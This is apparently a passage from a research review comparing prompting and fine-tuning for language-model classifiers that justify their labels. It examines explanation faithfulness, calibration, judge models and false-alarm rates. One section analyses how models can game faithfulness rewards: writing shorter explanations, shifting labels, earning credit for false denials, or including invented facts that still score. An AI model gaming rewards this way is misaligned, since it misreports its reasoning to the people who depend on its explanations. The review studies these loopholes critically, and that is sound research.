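CLSGen clearly beats prompting at predicting deaths, but on the 30-day task it only matches the conventional network. The comparison lacks a version of Llama fine-tuned on labels alone, so it does not show whether learning to explain improved or worsened the model's predictions.

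Another language model read each explanation without its label and inferred which label it supported. The inferred label differed from the written label in less than 0.2% of cases on the two death tasks and 4.8% on the medical claims. The model also rated more than 99% of the explanations readable, meaning free of nonsense words and broken-off sentences. The explanations were therefore consistent with their labels, but Yoon and colleagues did not check whether they were grounded, so an explanation that invented a tumour to support a prediction of death would pass both tests.

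CLSGen also produces two labels, one from the second network and one in the text, and they can disagree. Agreement between them, measured by kappa, was about 0.61 on the death tasks and 0.87 on the medical claims. A doctor who acts on the probability may therefore be reading an explanation for a different label.

In the development set for the 30-day task, the data filter discarded 138 of the 302 patients who died but only 101 of the 7,203 who survived. Yoon and colleagues point out that this may remove noise as well as useful examples. If a patient left hospital in a stable condition and died in a car crash on the way home, nothing in the note could explain the death. Forcing the teacher to explain it would teach the student to invent reasons, but discarding such cases leaves fewer examples of deaths, which are already rare.

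### FaithLens: rewarding explanations that help another model

Si, Wang and colleagues (2025) went further in *FaithLens* by rewarding explanations directly. Given a document and a claim, their model writes its reasoning, then a short explanation for the user, and finally labels the claim as supported or unsupported by the document.

The researchers started with 35,554 labelled pairs of documents and claims. DeepSeek-V3.2-Think wrote the reasoning, explanation and label for each pair without seeing the correct label. Three filters then reduced the data to 11,929 examples:

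- **Label:** the teacher's label has to match the dataset's. This removed 14,258 examples, or 40% of the total.
- **Explanation:** adding the explanation has to make the correct label more probable for the untrained Llama 3.1 8B, which has already seen the document, the claim and the teacher's reasoning. This removed 4,363 examples.
- **Diversity:** the example, when placed in a prompt, has to make the correct label more probable for at least half of ten varied test cases. This removed 5,004 examples.

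After fine-tuning Llama on the remaining examples, Si and colleagues applied reinforcement learning with another 16,714 pairs. The model wrote seven outputs for each pair, and the algorithm made those with above-average rewards more probable. The reward was a sum of three scores, each 0 or 1:

R = R_label + R_explanation + R_format

The first score rewards a correct label. For the second, an untrained copy of Llama, which the paper calls a novice, reads the document, the claim and the explanation. The explanation earns a point if the novice then gives the correct label. The third score rewards the required format.

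On 12 test sets, FaithLens reached an average macro F1 of 86.4, compared with 86.1 for GPT-5.2, 84.4 for its teacher model and 76.1 for GPT-4o, all prompted zero-shot. Adding solved examples to the prompt raised GPT-4o to 82.5 and OpenAI's o1 from 76.8 to 85.1, which removed much of FaithLens's lead over them. Si and colleagues did not report a few-shot result for GPT-5.2.

GPT-4.1 rated the explanations for readability, helpfulness and informativeness. The table shows what happened when the researchers left out parts of the method:

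| Version | Macro F1 of the labels | Rating of the explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B without training | 56.3 | 71.9 |
| Label-only fine-tuning on all the data | 79.1 | none written |
| FaithLens | 86.4 | 90.4 |
| FaithLens without data filters | 81.2 | 82.3 |
| FaithLens without the explanation filter | 85.8 | 83.4 |
| FaithLens without reinforcement learning | 82.6 | 83.8 |
| FaithLens without the explanation reward | 85.7 | 84.7 |

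The explanation filter and the explanation reward each added six or seven points to the ratings but less than one point to the labels' macro F1. Most of the benefit to the labels from writing text first seems to come from the long reasoning rather than the short explanation. Before reinforcement learning, a version trained to write only the explanation and the label scored 75.8, below label-only fine-tuning, while one trained on only the reasoning and the label scored 81.2.

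GPT-4.1 rated only the explanations for correct labels, and its three criteria did not include whether the document supported every statement in the explanation. In a smaller test, three students compared FaithLens's explanations with GPT-4o's for 120 items. They found FaithLens's more informative in 47% of cases and less informative in 12%, with ties in the rest. GPT-4o's were slightly more readable.

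In one of the paper's examples, a claim mentioned two US laws, including the Lanham Act. The explanation from FaithLens was that the document named several other laws, such as the Truth in Lending Act, but not the Lanham Act. A reader can check this against the document, but the reward does not require checkable evidence. A false reason that points to the correct label can earn the point, and so can an explanation that only gives the novice the answer.

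When Si and colleagues used the much stronger DeepSeek-V3.2-Think as the novice, the explanations' rating fell to 86.5. They suggest that a strong model can ignore a bad explanation and still answer correctly, so bad explanations earn rewards. A weak novice depends more on the explanation, but is probably also easier to mislead.

A groundedness reward would instead give a point only if a checker found support in the message for every claim. FaithLens could be that checker, since it was trained to decide whether a text supports a claim. Any mistakes it made would become part of the training signal.

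### When justifications lower accuracy

Fine-tuning on text as well as labels does not always improve labelling, though it did for FaithLens. Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Rationales Are Not Silver Bullets*, fine-tuned Llama 2 7B twice on each of 18 tasks, once with labels alone and once with justifications followed by labels. GPT-3.5 wrote the justifications, with up to ten tries for each, and the researchers kept those that led to the correct answer.

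Accuracy fell on 11 of the 18 tasks. It rose by more than 40% on all four sets of mathematical problems and also improved on both sets of science exam questions. The losses were all among the other 12 tasks, which included sentiment, topic and entailment tasks and were closer to ordinary classification. Zhu and colleagues saw the same mixture of gains and losses with other models and with justifications from newer teachers.

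By reliability, Zhu and colleagues mean calibration, or whether a model's confidence matches how often it is right. They sampled ten answers to each question and used the share that agreed with the most common answer as the model's confidence. They then sorted the answers into ten groups by confidence and calculated

calibration error = Σ (share of answers in the group) · |accuracy − average confidence|

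Training with justifications gave a lower calibration error on 12 of the 18 tasks than training on labels alone. On the five tasks with the largest improvements, the average error was 0.506 with labels alone and 0.059 with justifications. The label-only models were apparently confident in many wrong answers.

The two effects were closely related, with a correlation of 0.97. The fitted line was

reduction in calibration error = 0.748 · (change in accuracy) + 0.046

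By this line, calibration should improve unless justifications lower accuracy by more than about six percentage points. But a well-calibrated model can still hallucinate. If it is right 70% of the time when it is 70% confident, its calibration is perfect even if every justification contains an invented fact.

Zhu and colleagues found larger gains from justifications on tasks where label-only models were less accurate, suggesting that justifications help more on difficult tasks. The printed formula for this trend has a plus sign that contradicts it. With a minus sign, the formula predicts gains when label-only accuracy is below about 84%. A team could therefore train a label-only model first to see how much room there is for improvement.

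To find out why justifications lowered accuracy, the researchers replaced them with meaningless tokens of the same total length. Accuracy returned to the label-only level. This suggests that the content of the justifications was the main cause, rather than the label's small weight in the average loss, since the meaningless tokens reduced that weight just as much.

Zhu and colleagues also examined 100 cases in which the label-only model was right and the model trained with justifications was wrong. They classed 57% of the justifications as unreasonable, 18% as off-topic and 23% as trivial repetitions of the question. The answer did not follow from the justification in only 2% of cases. One off-topic case involved a story about the computer company Sun Microsystems postponing a user conference. The model's justification was that this was a decision by a company, and it chose "business" instead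 of "science and technology". The justification relied on the wrong feature of the story, though it contained no invented facts.

### Training a model to report what moved it

The methods so far reward justifications that lead to the right label or help a reader reach it. Training for faithfulness instead aims to make the justification state what influenced the model's label, even if that was a bad reason.

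An early attempt had mixed results. In *On the Hardness of Faithful Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Ley, Tanneru and colleagues (2024) fed models their own reasoning one step at a time and recorded how probable the final answer became after each step. Reasoning scored well if the answer became probable only after most of the steps. The researchers then fine-tuned GPT-3.5 and Llama 3 8B on the highest-scoring examples.

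In one version of this training, GPT-3.5's score rose from 0.40 to 0.51 on logic questions, while its accuracy fell from 47% to 43%, a difference within the margin of error. The score fell slightly on algebra problems. On TruthfulQA, which tests for common misconceptions, Llama's reasoning became more faithful by this measure, but its accuracy dropped by about 20%.

As in the tests by Lobo and colleagues, a model that can already answer without step-by-step reasoning scores low even when its reasoning is faithful. Training could therefore raise the score by making the model worse at answering directly.

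Doi and colleagues made their training explanations from the model's own behaviour. For each text x, they blanked out one word w at a time and measured how much less probable the model's label ŷ became:

influence of w = p(ŷ | x) − p(ŷ | x without w)

They then trained the model to name the most influential word, to blank it out, or to replace it with a word that would change the label. Each training example included the label the model had given, right or wrong.

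This training improved the faithfulness score in 15 of 18 comparisons across sentiment, entailment and news topics. On sentiment texts, the share of the larger model's edits that changed the label as intended rose from 30% to 60%. All the other scores remained below 50%, partly because the training explanations were imperfect too. On a sample of sentiment texts, they passed the test only 30% to 44% of the time.

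Some of the improvement carried over to other tasks. Training the larger model to name influential words in sentiment texts also raised its score by 0.072 on entailment and 0.044 on news topics. Training on one type of explanation often helped with the other two. But models trained to blank out or replace words had trouble with tasks they had not been trained on.

Cheah, Siegel and colleagues (2026), in *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness*, applied reinforcement learning to ordinary prose explanations. They inserted either a random word or a hint into each question and checked whether the model's answer changed. In one example, Jordan stayed late to finish a colleague's report, and the model had to say why. If adding "secretly" changed its answer from "to be helpful" to "to take credit", a faithful explanation would mention that word.

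Let I be 1 if the insertion changed the answer and 0 otherwise, and let M be 1 if the explanation mentioned the insertion and 0 otherwise. The reward was 1 when M equalled I and 0 otherwise, so the model also got no reward if it mentioned an inserted word that had made no difference. The faithfulness score was the correlation between I and M over the whole dataset. The researchers balanced the data so that half the insertions changed the answer, so always mentioning the insertion, or never mentioning it, would score zero.

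Scores started near zero and, after training on random words, reached 0.536 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.404 for Qwen3 8B. With hints such as "My teacher believes the answer is A", they reached 0.664 and 0.607. If both kinds of error were equally common, a score of 0.664 would mean that about 83% of explanations were correct, compared with 50% at a score of zero. The highest score on datasets left out of training was 0.691.

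The researchers also used supervised fine-tuning to teach the models to answer "yes" or "no" when asked whether an insertion had changed their answer. The models learned this well, but their explanations still did not mention the influence. In the test with hints, the paper reports the same scores for this fine-tuning as for reinforcement learning, 0.664 and 0.607, so one pair may be a copying error.

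### Scoring better without being more truthful

A model can satisfy these rewards without becoming more truthful. Cheah and colleagues looked for two simple ways to do this: copying large parts of the question to ensure that the explanation mentions the inserted word, and writing shorter explanations to reduce the risk of mentioning it by mistake. They found no sign of copying, but explanations did become shorter, especially when they left the insertion out. The shorter explanations may omit context a person would need to check the decision.

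Their method of detecting mentions leaves another loophole. The program looks only for the inserted word or a grammatical variant of it, so it counts a denial as an admission. A model that writes "The word 'secretly' did not affect my decision" is therefore rewarded when the statement is false and penalised when it is true.

A model can also improve its score by changing its labels. Cheah and colleagues used the model's answers before training to determine which insertions were influential, and did not update this record after training. They acknowledge that some of the gain may come from the trained model's answers shifting towards the old record, and they did not measure how the model's accuracy changed.

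A similar doubt applies to the results of Doi and colleagues. They report no significant loss of accuracy, but after the larger model learned to name influential words, its accuracy fell from 81.5% to 59.7% on news topics and from 81.4% to 65.3% on entailment. A less certain classifier may change its label more easily when a word is removed, which would raise the faithfulness score even if the model was no better at naming influential words. Lower certainty can't explain everything, since the smaller model also lost accuracy on news topics but its faithfulness score fell.

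Doi and colleagues checked whether the models had memorised a list of words to name. A model trained on sentiment named words such as "hate" and "love" in sentiment texts, but "Iraq" and "Google" in news articles. It had therefore not memorised a list, though it could still have learned to pick striking words in general.

None of these rewards tests the rest of the justification. Suppose someone adds "My manager thinks this is a refund request" to the parcel message, and the model changes its label and writes, "The manager thinks this is a refund request, and the customer demands £20 back." This justification would earn the full reward under Cheah and colleagues' rule because it mentions the manager, even though the demand for £20 is invented.

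Testing a model on an influence that its training did not cover can show whether it has learned a broader habit of disclosure. Llama scored 0.178 on hints after training only on random words. Cheah and colleagues consider this suggestive because the two kinds of insertion are so different. Training Llama on hints did not produce a similar gain on random words, and Qwen showed no such transfer in either direction.

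## Comparisons on judgement tasks and the trade-offs they show

A shop choosing between zero-shot prompting, few-shot examples and fine-tuning needs to know which gives the most correct labels and the soundest justifications. A fair test would apply all three to the same model and the same messages, and score both the labels and the justifications.

The comparison can mislead if the shop leaves out any of these conditions. If it compares a small fine-tuned model with a large prompted one, it cannot separate the effect of training from the effect of size. If it tests each approach on different messages, one set may be easier. Without a zero-shot result, it cannot tell whether the solved examples were worth adding. If it scores only the labels, it cannot tell whether the justifications are hallucinated.

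### Seven studies and their gaps

Three studies compare approaches on judgement tasks. *Are LLMs Enough for Hyperpartisan, Fake, Polarized and Harmful Content Detection?* (Maggini, Merzougui and colleagues, 2025) classifies news and tweets. *AIn't Nothing But a Survey?* (Von der Heyde, Haensch and colleagues, 2025) sorts answers to a German survey question. *Towards Automated Fact-Checking of Real-World Claims* (Sahitaj, Maab and colleagues) rates the truth of political claims and also scores the justifications.

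Four more studies examine trade-offs that comparing accuracy alone can miss. *Fine-Tuned In-Context Learners for Efficient Adaptation* (Bornschein, Lyle and colleagues, 2025) varies the number of labelled examples. *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) measures the amount of computation used. *An Empirical Study of LLM-as-a-Judge for LLM Evaluation* (Huang, Qu and colleagues, 2024) tests fine-tuned models on tasks outside their training. *Reasoning's Razor* (Chegini, Kazemi and colleagues, 2025) examines classifiers that must raise very few false alarms.

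| Study | Same model throughout | Same test items | Approaches | Justifications scored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maggini and colleagues | Yes, for three models | Yes | All three | No |
| von der Heyde and colleagues | Only for GPT-4o | No | All three | No |
| Sahitaj and colleagues | No | Unclear | Few-shot, fine-tuning | Only for few-shot |
| Bornschein and colleagues | Yes | Yes | Few-shot, fine-tuning | No |
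| Jayarao and colleagues | Yes | Yes | Zero-shot, few-shot | No |
| Huang and colleagues | No | Yes | All three | No |
| Chegini and colleagues | Yes | Yes | Zero-shot, fine-tuning | No |

None of the seven meets every condition. Among earlier studies, the Japanese bar exam study counted false references but did not fine-tune any models. Lee and colleagues come closer because they scored justifications from the same models before and after training, but they worked with images.

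### Ten datasets in five languages

Maggini and colleagues tested Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral Nemo and Qwen2.5 7B on ten datasets in English, Spanish, Portuguese, Arabic and Bulgarian. Depending on the dataset, the models had to detect fake news, harmful tweets about COVID-19 or hyperpartisan news, which reports real events with a strong political slant, or classify an article's political leaning as left, centre or right. The researchers tried short and detailed zero-shot prompts, codebooks, solved examples and chain of thought. They also fine-tuned each model on between 645 and 45,066 labelled items, depending on the dataset.

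Fine-tuning gave the better result in 28 of 33 cases. The table compares some of the prompted F1 scores with those of the same model after fine-tuning:

| Task | Model | Prompt | Prompted | Fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Political leaning, average of two datasets | Llama | Zero-shot | 0.416 | 0.792 |
| Fake news, English | Mistral | Chain of thought | 0.623 | 0.855 |
| Harmful tweets, Bulgarian | Mistral | Codebook | 0.864 | 0.946 |
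| Harmful tweets, Arabic | Qwen | Zero-shot | 0.851 | 0.863 |
| Hyperpartisan articles | Llama | Codebook | 0.810 | 0.820 |
| Hyperpartisan headlines | Llama | Few-shot | 0.811 | 0.782 |
| Harmful tweets, English | Qwen | Few-shot | 0.833 | 0.806 |

The gap was widest on political leaning, where the two training sets had 17,403 and 45,066 items. On hyperpartisan articles, with only 645 training items, a codebook did almost as well as fine-tuning. More training data may explain the difference, but political leaning is also harder to define in a prompt.

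The few-shot scores probably overstate how well prompting works. Llama's F1 on hyperpartisan articles fell from 0.751 in the one-shot setting to 0.587 with ten shots, and no single number of examples was best in every case. Picking the highest score after seeing all the test results gives few-shot prompting an advantage it would not have in practice.

Maggini and colleagues call the codebook generally the best kind of prompt, but it came first on only three of the ten datasets. It helped almost every model on harmful tweets but generally lowered scores on political leaning. Chain of thought usually did worse, but their version was unusual because it led the model through sentiment, rhetoric, framing and ideology, and asked it to identify with a political leaning. The result is therefore weak evidence about simpler instructions to reason before answering.

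Some of the chain-of-thought scores are also suspiciously low. Mistral classified only 16.8% of Spanish articles correctly, though half were fake and random guessing would have scored about 50%. The researchers attribute the low scores to languages that were rare in the training data, but Spanish is not rare. They counted unreadable outputs as wrong but report few of them. The model may have systematically chosen the wrong label, which someone could have discovered by reading its reasoning.

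On six of the ten datasets, the best fine-tuned model was an encoder, a kind of model that classifies text but does not generate it. On hyperpartisan articles, the encoder RoBERTa-large scored 0.865 with 354 million parameters, while the best fine-tuned language model scored 0.820 with about 8 billion. The most accurate classifier on most of these datasets therefore cannot write a justification, and anyone using it would need a second model to explain labels chosen by the encoder.

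### Coding answers to a survey

Von der Heyde and colleagues used 5,072 short answers from a German panel survey, in which people gave their reasons for taking part. Two researchers had sorted the answers into 22 categories, such as "curiosity", "incentive" and "help science", with a kappa of 0.91.

GPT-4o's macro F1 was about 0.7 whether the prompt contained only the category names, added descriptions, or gave one example per category, which did best at 0.71. Fine-tuning on 4,048 answers raised it to 0.87, 16 points above the few-shot prompt. Examples helped the two smaller models more. Llama 3.2 3B and Mistral Nemo both gained 18 points over the plain zero-shot prompt but stayed well below GPT-4o.

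Most of the gain from fine-tuning came from answers that gave no real reason. The human coders had coded responses such as "don't know" and "xxx" as "no reason", but with prompting alone, GPT-4o left more than 60% of the answers in this category without a label, as if there were nothing to classify. After fine-tuning, only four answers in the whole test set had no label.

Macro F1 makes such a correction look large because each of the 22 categories has equal weight. Raising the scores of just three categories by 0.7 each would add about 9.5 points to the average. Fine-tuning may therefore have taught GPT-4o a few of the coders' conventions more than it improved the model's understanding of people's motives. A simple program could apply the convention for answers like "xxx" before they reach the model.

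The comparison is also slightly uneven because the researchers tested the prompts on all 5,072 answers but the fine-tuned model on only the 1,024 left out of training. They kept the category proportions the same in the training and test sets, so the difference in test answers is unlikely to explain the 16-point gap. With so many categories, though, some scores must be based on only a few test answers.

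In earlier research, a support vector machine, an older kind of classifier, reached a median F1 of 0.83 across the categories after training on about 5,000 coded answers from the same survey. GPT-4o reached at most 0.72 with prompting and 0.88 with fine-tuning. A team that already has thousands of labels may therefore gain little from a language model unless it also wants reasons for the labels. This study didn't assess such reasons, because it prompted the models not to explain their answers.

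### Fact-checking with scored justifications

Sahitaj and colleagues did score justifications. They collected 17,856 claims by public figures, and the verdicts on them, from PolitiFact, a US fact-checking organisation. They tested four Llama 3 models with 3, 8 or 70 billion parameters. Each prompt contained one solved example per label, and the models wrote an analysis, then a verdict, then a short explanation. In one condition, the models also received up to ten web search results.

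TIGERScore, a language model trained to find errors in text, then scored the output. It subtracts between 0.5 and 5 points for each error, so a score closer to zero is better. The table shows the results with search results in the prompt:

| Model | Macro F1, five labels | Text score, five labels | Macro F1, two labels | Text score, two labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.259 | −3.12 | 0.647 | −3.15 |
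| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.278 | −2.58 | 0.668 | −2.74 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.335 | −2.47 | 0.708 | −2.43 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.351 | −1.69 | 0.747 | −1.74 |

Reducing the number of labels from five to two more than doubled the F1 scores, partly because guessing becomes easier, but it hardly changed the quality of the text. Label scores can therefore rise without any improvement in the justifications. Conversely, of the two largest models, Llama 3.3 was only slightly better than Llama 3.1 at choosing among five labels, but it lost about a third fewer points for errors in its text.

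Search results improved both outcomes. For Llama 3.3 with five labels, macro F1 rose from 0.314 to 0.351 and the text score from −2.36 to −1.69. This agrees with the bar exam results, where supplying statutes reduced false references for two of the three models.

TIGERScore also penalises uninformative or incoherent text, however, so it does not measure hallucination alone. Sahitaj and colleagues did not have people check its scores. Their example of a good justification concerns a claim that a map from Sarah Palin's political committee had incited a shooting. Llama 3.3 correctly labelled the claim false and added that a court had ruled for *The New York Times* in Palin's defamation case. The three search results printed in the paper do not mention a ruling. If that statement came from the model's training data rather than another search result, it counts as hallucinated here.

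The study also fine-tuned ModernBERT, an encoder, on labels alone. Llama 3.3 with few-shot prompting scored higher, at 0.721 to ModernBERT's 0.696 with two labels and 0.357 to 0.317 with five. But Llama 3.3 is a far larger model, so the result does not show that prompting beats fine-tuning. Llama 3.3's training data also ended in December 2023, after PolitiFact had published nearly all of these verdicts, so it may have included some of them. The researchers removed fact-checking sites from the search results, but they could not remove them from the training data.

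All the language models in these three comparisons date from 2024, and most are small. Newer models may need fine-tuning less. In tests by Si and colleagues, zero-shot GPT-5.2 came within 0.3 points of an 8-billion-parameter model fine-tuned for the task.

### How many labelled examples fine-tuning needs

The survey researchers used 22 examples for few-shot prompting and 4,048 for fine-tuning. Bornschein and colleagues tested how few examples fine-tuning needs. They gave three sizes of Gemma 2 between 3 and 150 examples for each of 23 difficult tasks from the BIG-Bench Hard collection.

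The researchers tested few-shot prompting and fine-tuning both separately and together. For the combination, each training text contained several solved examples followed by another item and its answer, so the model was trained to answer from a few-shot prompt. The test prompts also included examples. The table gives average accuracy. For most tasks, the larger training set had 150 examples.

| Examples available | Approach | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 2 9B | Gemma 2 27B |
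|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | Few-shot | 37.2% | 57.1% | 64.6% |
| 30 | Fine-tuning | 27.3% | 52.8% | 62.6% |
| 30 | Combination | 55.3% | 68.7% | 72.3% |
| About 150 | Few-shot | 37.6% | 56.6% | 64.2% |
| About 150 | Fine-tuning | 50.7% | 69.7% | 72.6% |
| About 150 | Combination | 67.5% | 78.7% | 81.8% |

Bornschein and colleagues report that fine-tuning often overtakes few-shot prompting with as few as 10 to 100 examples, but that range includes fine-tuning combined with few-shot prompting. Ordinary fine-tuning was still behind on average with 30 examples and clearly ahead with about 150, because few-shot prompting hardly improved with more data. The training method also matters. With low-rank adapters, fine-tuning the 9B model on 30 examples gave 59.1%, about level with few-shot prompting.

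With so few examples, setting some aside to choose the training settings leaves too little data for training. The researchers tested the model on each example before training on it, so every example served both purposes. Using one setting for every task, rather than choosing it separately for each, lowered the score of ordinary fine-tuning by up to 9.5 points, but that of the combination by at most 2.7.

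These results probably overstate what a shop would gain, since most of the prompts contained examples but no instructions. In the parcel case, this would mean a few-shot prompt without the two definitions. Many of the tasks are also closer to puzzles than to judging a text. On a separate set of 11 language tasks, most with only 50 examples, ordinary fine-tuning and few-shot prompting were less than three points apart at every model size, and the combination was still best.

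The benefit of fine-tuning also depends on whether the model already has the skill. On a task about counting digits in strings of zeros and ones, the largest Gemma model stayed below 2% accuracy with 300 examples in the prompt but reached 100% after fine-tuning on about 100 examples. For translation from Kurdish and Bemba into English, fine-tuning slightly lowered performance. Current models are already good at reading complaints about parcels, so the shop's task is probably more like translation, except where its staff follow unwritten conventions.

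A few dozen labels take little work to collect, but the experiments did not involve justifications. Fine-tuning on justifications would also require someone to write or check a reason for each example. Bad reasons would matter more in a small set, since three invented reasons among 30 examples would make up a tenth of the training data.

### What each approach costs to run

Examples in the prompt take little effort to collect, but the model has to process them again with every new item. Jayarao and colleagues measured this with small Qwen 3 models used as LLM judges. The models chose the better of two answers to each question, and the researchers ran each pair in both orders.

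The table shows the 4B model's results, averaged over four categories of questions. A plain prompt without reasoning had an accuracy of 79.1%, and the amount of computing it used is set to 1 as the baseline.

| Addition to the plain prompt | Gain in accuracy, points | Computing cost |
|---|---|---|
| Three solved examples | 3.1 | 3.7 |
| Seven solved examples | 4.5 | 8.2 |
| Combining several answers | 0.9 | 3.0 |
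| Written scoring criteria | 4.9 | 1.3 |
| A reference answer from a stronger model | 6.2 | 1.4 |
| Reasoning before the verdict | 10.5 | 1.8 |

Reasoning improved results more than twice as much as seven examples did, with less than a quarter of the computing. Written criteria also did slightly better than seven examples, with less than a sixth of the computing. The computing figure for the reference answer appears to leave out what the stronger model used to write that answer.

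Reasoning did not have its usual advantage on safety questions. With the 4B model, accuracy was 95.3% with written criteria, 91.7% with seven examples and 87.7% with reasoning. Jayarao and colleagues attribute this to the fact that safety judgements apply a specific policy. Their criteria described a proper refusal and penalised refusing harmless requests. Content moderation is more like this task than like a mathematics problem, so a moderator should probably improve the written policy first. However, the model must be able to follow the policy. With the smallest model, the criteria lowered accuracy on safety from 47.8% to 44.0%, both worse than guessing.

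The eightfold increase in prompt length from few-shot prompting would be smaller for short messages. Each solved example in this study contained a question and two full answers, so it was about as long as the item to judge. In the parcel case, the instructions and message might take 115 tokens and each example 30, so seven examples would add 210 tokens and make the prompt about 2.8 times as long. A program can also store and reuse the computation for the part of the prompt that never changes.

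Counting computing operations understates how long reasoning takes. A model can process all the tokens of a prompt together but must write its output one token at a time, and Bornschein and colleagues found that writing is often much slower. A 60-token justification also takes many more steps to write than a one-word label, whichever approach produces it. If nobody reads the justifications for most messages, the shop can save time by requesting them only for labels that someone will review.

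Jayarao and colleagues did not test fine-tuning. Training costs money before the model classifies any messages, but the trained model may not need examples or long definitions in its prompt. Fine-tuning is worth the cost when a shop has many messages to classify and rarely changes its categories.

### Using a fine-tuned model on another task

Users of a zero-shot classifier can change its definitions by editing the prompt. Huang and colleagues found that fine-tuned models can lose much of this flexibility. They tested four open models from 2023, each fine-tuned to judge the answers of other language models. JudgeLM and PandaLM were trained to compare two answers, Prometheus to grade one at a time, and Auto-J to do both.

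| Judge | Accuracy, JudgeLM's test | Accuracy, PandaLM's test | Correlation with the reference grades, Prometheus's test |
|---|---|---|---|
| JudgeLM | 82.4% | 68.2% | 0.40 |
| PandaLM | 66.4% | 69.0% | 0.42 |
| Auto-J | 77.8% | 72.2% | 0.61 |
| Prometheus | 24.6% | 29.0% | 0.86 |
| GPT-4, prompted | 84.2% | 75.8% | 0.74 |

Prometheus was better than GPT-4 at the kind of grading it was trained to do, but very poor at comparing answers. Grading each answer separately and comparing the grades raised its accuracy to 54.2% and 45.3%, still well behind the others. Huang and colleagues write that all four models did best on their own tests, but Auto-J beat PandaLM on PandaLM's test. Auto-J was trained on a wider range of material, which may have helped. The correct answers for the test on which GPT-4 scored 84.2% came from GPT-4 itself, so that score overstates its accuracy.

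New instructions had little effect on the fine-tuned judges. Huang and colleagues asked Auto-J and Prometheus to judge one specific property, such as whether an answer was factual or toxic. The two models did about as well, and often slightly better, with their original general prompt. A shop that fine-tuned such a model and then changed the definition of "refund request" in the prompt might see no change in the labels.

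When Huang and colleagues told JudgeLM and PandaLM to explain before judging, both kept their old output format and wrote no explanation first. Models trained only on labels can lose their explanations in a similar way. Adding solved examples to the prompt lowered JudgeLM's accuracy on PandaLM's test from 68.2% to 41.1%. Huang and colleagues say that prompted models benefited from examples, but GPT-4's accuracy on the same test also fell, from 75.8% to 64.9%, so badly chosen examples may account for some of the drop.

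The fine-tuned judges also preferred answers that merely looked good. On four sets of pairs in which the wrong answer was more polished or longer, they chose correctly in 17% to 47% of cases, below the 50% expected from guessing. GPT-4 chose correctly in 64% to 77%. A fine-tuned judge used to check justifications may therefore accept hallucinated ones, because they can be as fluent as sound ones.

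Huang and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning turned the language models into classifiers for a single task. As evidence, they trained DeBERTa, an encoder about 20 times smaller, on the same data. It scored 81.3% on JudgeLM's test, close to JudgeLM's 82.4%, and did about as well as the original judge on two of the other three tests. The models trained on the same data also agreed with each other much more than with GPT-4. The ability to write therefore added little to the accuracy of the verdicts, though these results do not show whether the reasons some of the judges wrote were sound.

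They propose using both kinds of model. A fine-tuned judge assesses every item, and GPT-4 then reassesses the half with the least certain verdicts. This raised JudgeLM's average score over four tests from 69.7% to 77.5%, close to GPT-4's 78.9%, with half as many GPT-4 calls as using GPT-4 for every item. A shop could do the same with its messages and have the general model justify the labels it chooses. These justifications would still need checking, since the messages the first model labels with least certainty may lack the evidence for any label.

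The four judge models are now old, and narrow training data may have caused as much of the problem as fine-tuning itself. OpenAI fine-tuned its gpt-oss-safeguard models to classify content under whatever policy the developer supplies, in an attempt to keep the flexibility.

### When false alarms must be rare

The most accurate model can also be the wrong choice if a classifier has to avoid false alarms. A program can flag a text only if the model gives "unsafe" a probability above some threshold, instead of taking the most probable label. Raising the threshold reduces the false-positive rate (the share of safe texts that the program flags), but it also reduces recall (the share of unsafe texts that it flags).

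Chegini and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3 8B to detect unsafe content, then tested it with and without written reasoning before the label. Reasoning improved accuracy at the ordinary threshold. But when they raised the threshold until the model flagged at most 1% of safe texts, recall was 40.0% without reasoning and 13.8% with it.

The cause seems to be overconfidence, which is another form of the weakness in explain-then-predict. With reasoning, most probabilities were close to 0 or 1, even when the model was wrong. In one example, a model gave a safe text a 9% probability of being unsafe at the start of its reasoning and 99% at the end. Raising the threshold enough to remove such an error would also remove many correct flags.

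Fine-tuning made the gap between recall with and without reasoning much wider on this task. At the strict threshold, it raised recall without reasoning by 8.2 points, from about 32%, and lowered recall with reasoning by 15.7 points, from about 30%. On a second task, detecting answers that a source text did not support, fine-tuning improved recall both with and without reasoning.

Reasoning can help at strict thresholds. On one set of questions about COVID-19, the reasoning model QwQ-32B caught 70.6% of the unsupported answers with reasoning and 26.6% without. It made few false alarms there even at the ordinary threshold, so the stricter one reduced its recall only slightly. Averaging the probabilities from both modes raised recall to 79.2%, and across the other datasets the average generally matched or beat the better mode, though it requires running the model twice.

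The model's stated confidence was a poor substitute for its probabilities. For QwQ-32B on safety, recall at the strict threshold was 30.6% using the probabilities without reasoning, but 10.0% using stated confidence. On several datasets, recall using stated confidence was zero. A claim such as "I am 95% certain" in a justification should therefore carry little weight.

Chegini and colleagues did not check whether the reasoning was true. For a shop or a forum, their results suggest using the probabilities produced without reasoning, or the average, to decide which items to flag, and requesting a written justification only for those items. The model might still invent evidence for a mistaken flag, as it might whenever it predicts first and explains afterwards.

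### How many flags come with an argument for the wrong label

Even an excellent classifier produces many false positives when the category it detects is rare. Suppose 1,000 of a forum's 100,000 posts break its harassment rule. A classifier with 90% recall and a 1% false-positive rate correctly flags 900 of them, but it also flags 990 of the other 99,000 posts. If each flag comes with a justification that fits its label, more than half of the justifications support a wrong label.

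If π is the share of posts that break the rule, r is recall and f is the false-positive rate, the share of flags that are wrong is

(1 − π)f / (πr + (1 − π)f)

The table applies this formula to the same 100,000 posts, using the average rates that Chegini and colleagues measured for their fine-tuned safety model. Their test sets did not consist of forum posts, so the last three rows are only illustrative.

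| Classifier | Recall | False-positive rate | Correct flags | Wrong flags | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constructed example | 90% | 1% | 900 | 990 | 52% |
| No reasoning, strict threshold | 40.0% | 1% | 400 | 990 | 71% |
| Reasoning, strict threshold | 13.8% | 1% | 138 | 990 | 88% |
| Reasoning, ordinary threshold | 76.9% | 15.3% | 769 | 15,147 | 95% |

To bring the share of wrong flags down to 10% while keeping 90% recall, the forum would need a false-positive rate of about 0.1%.

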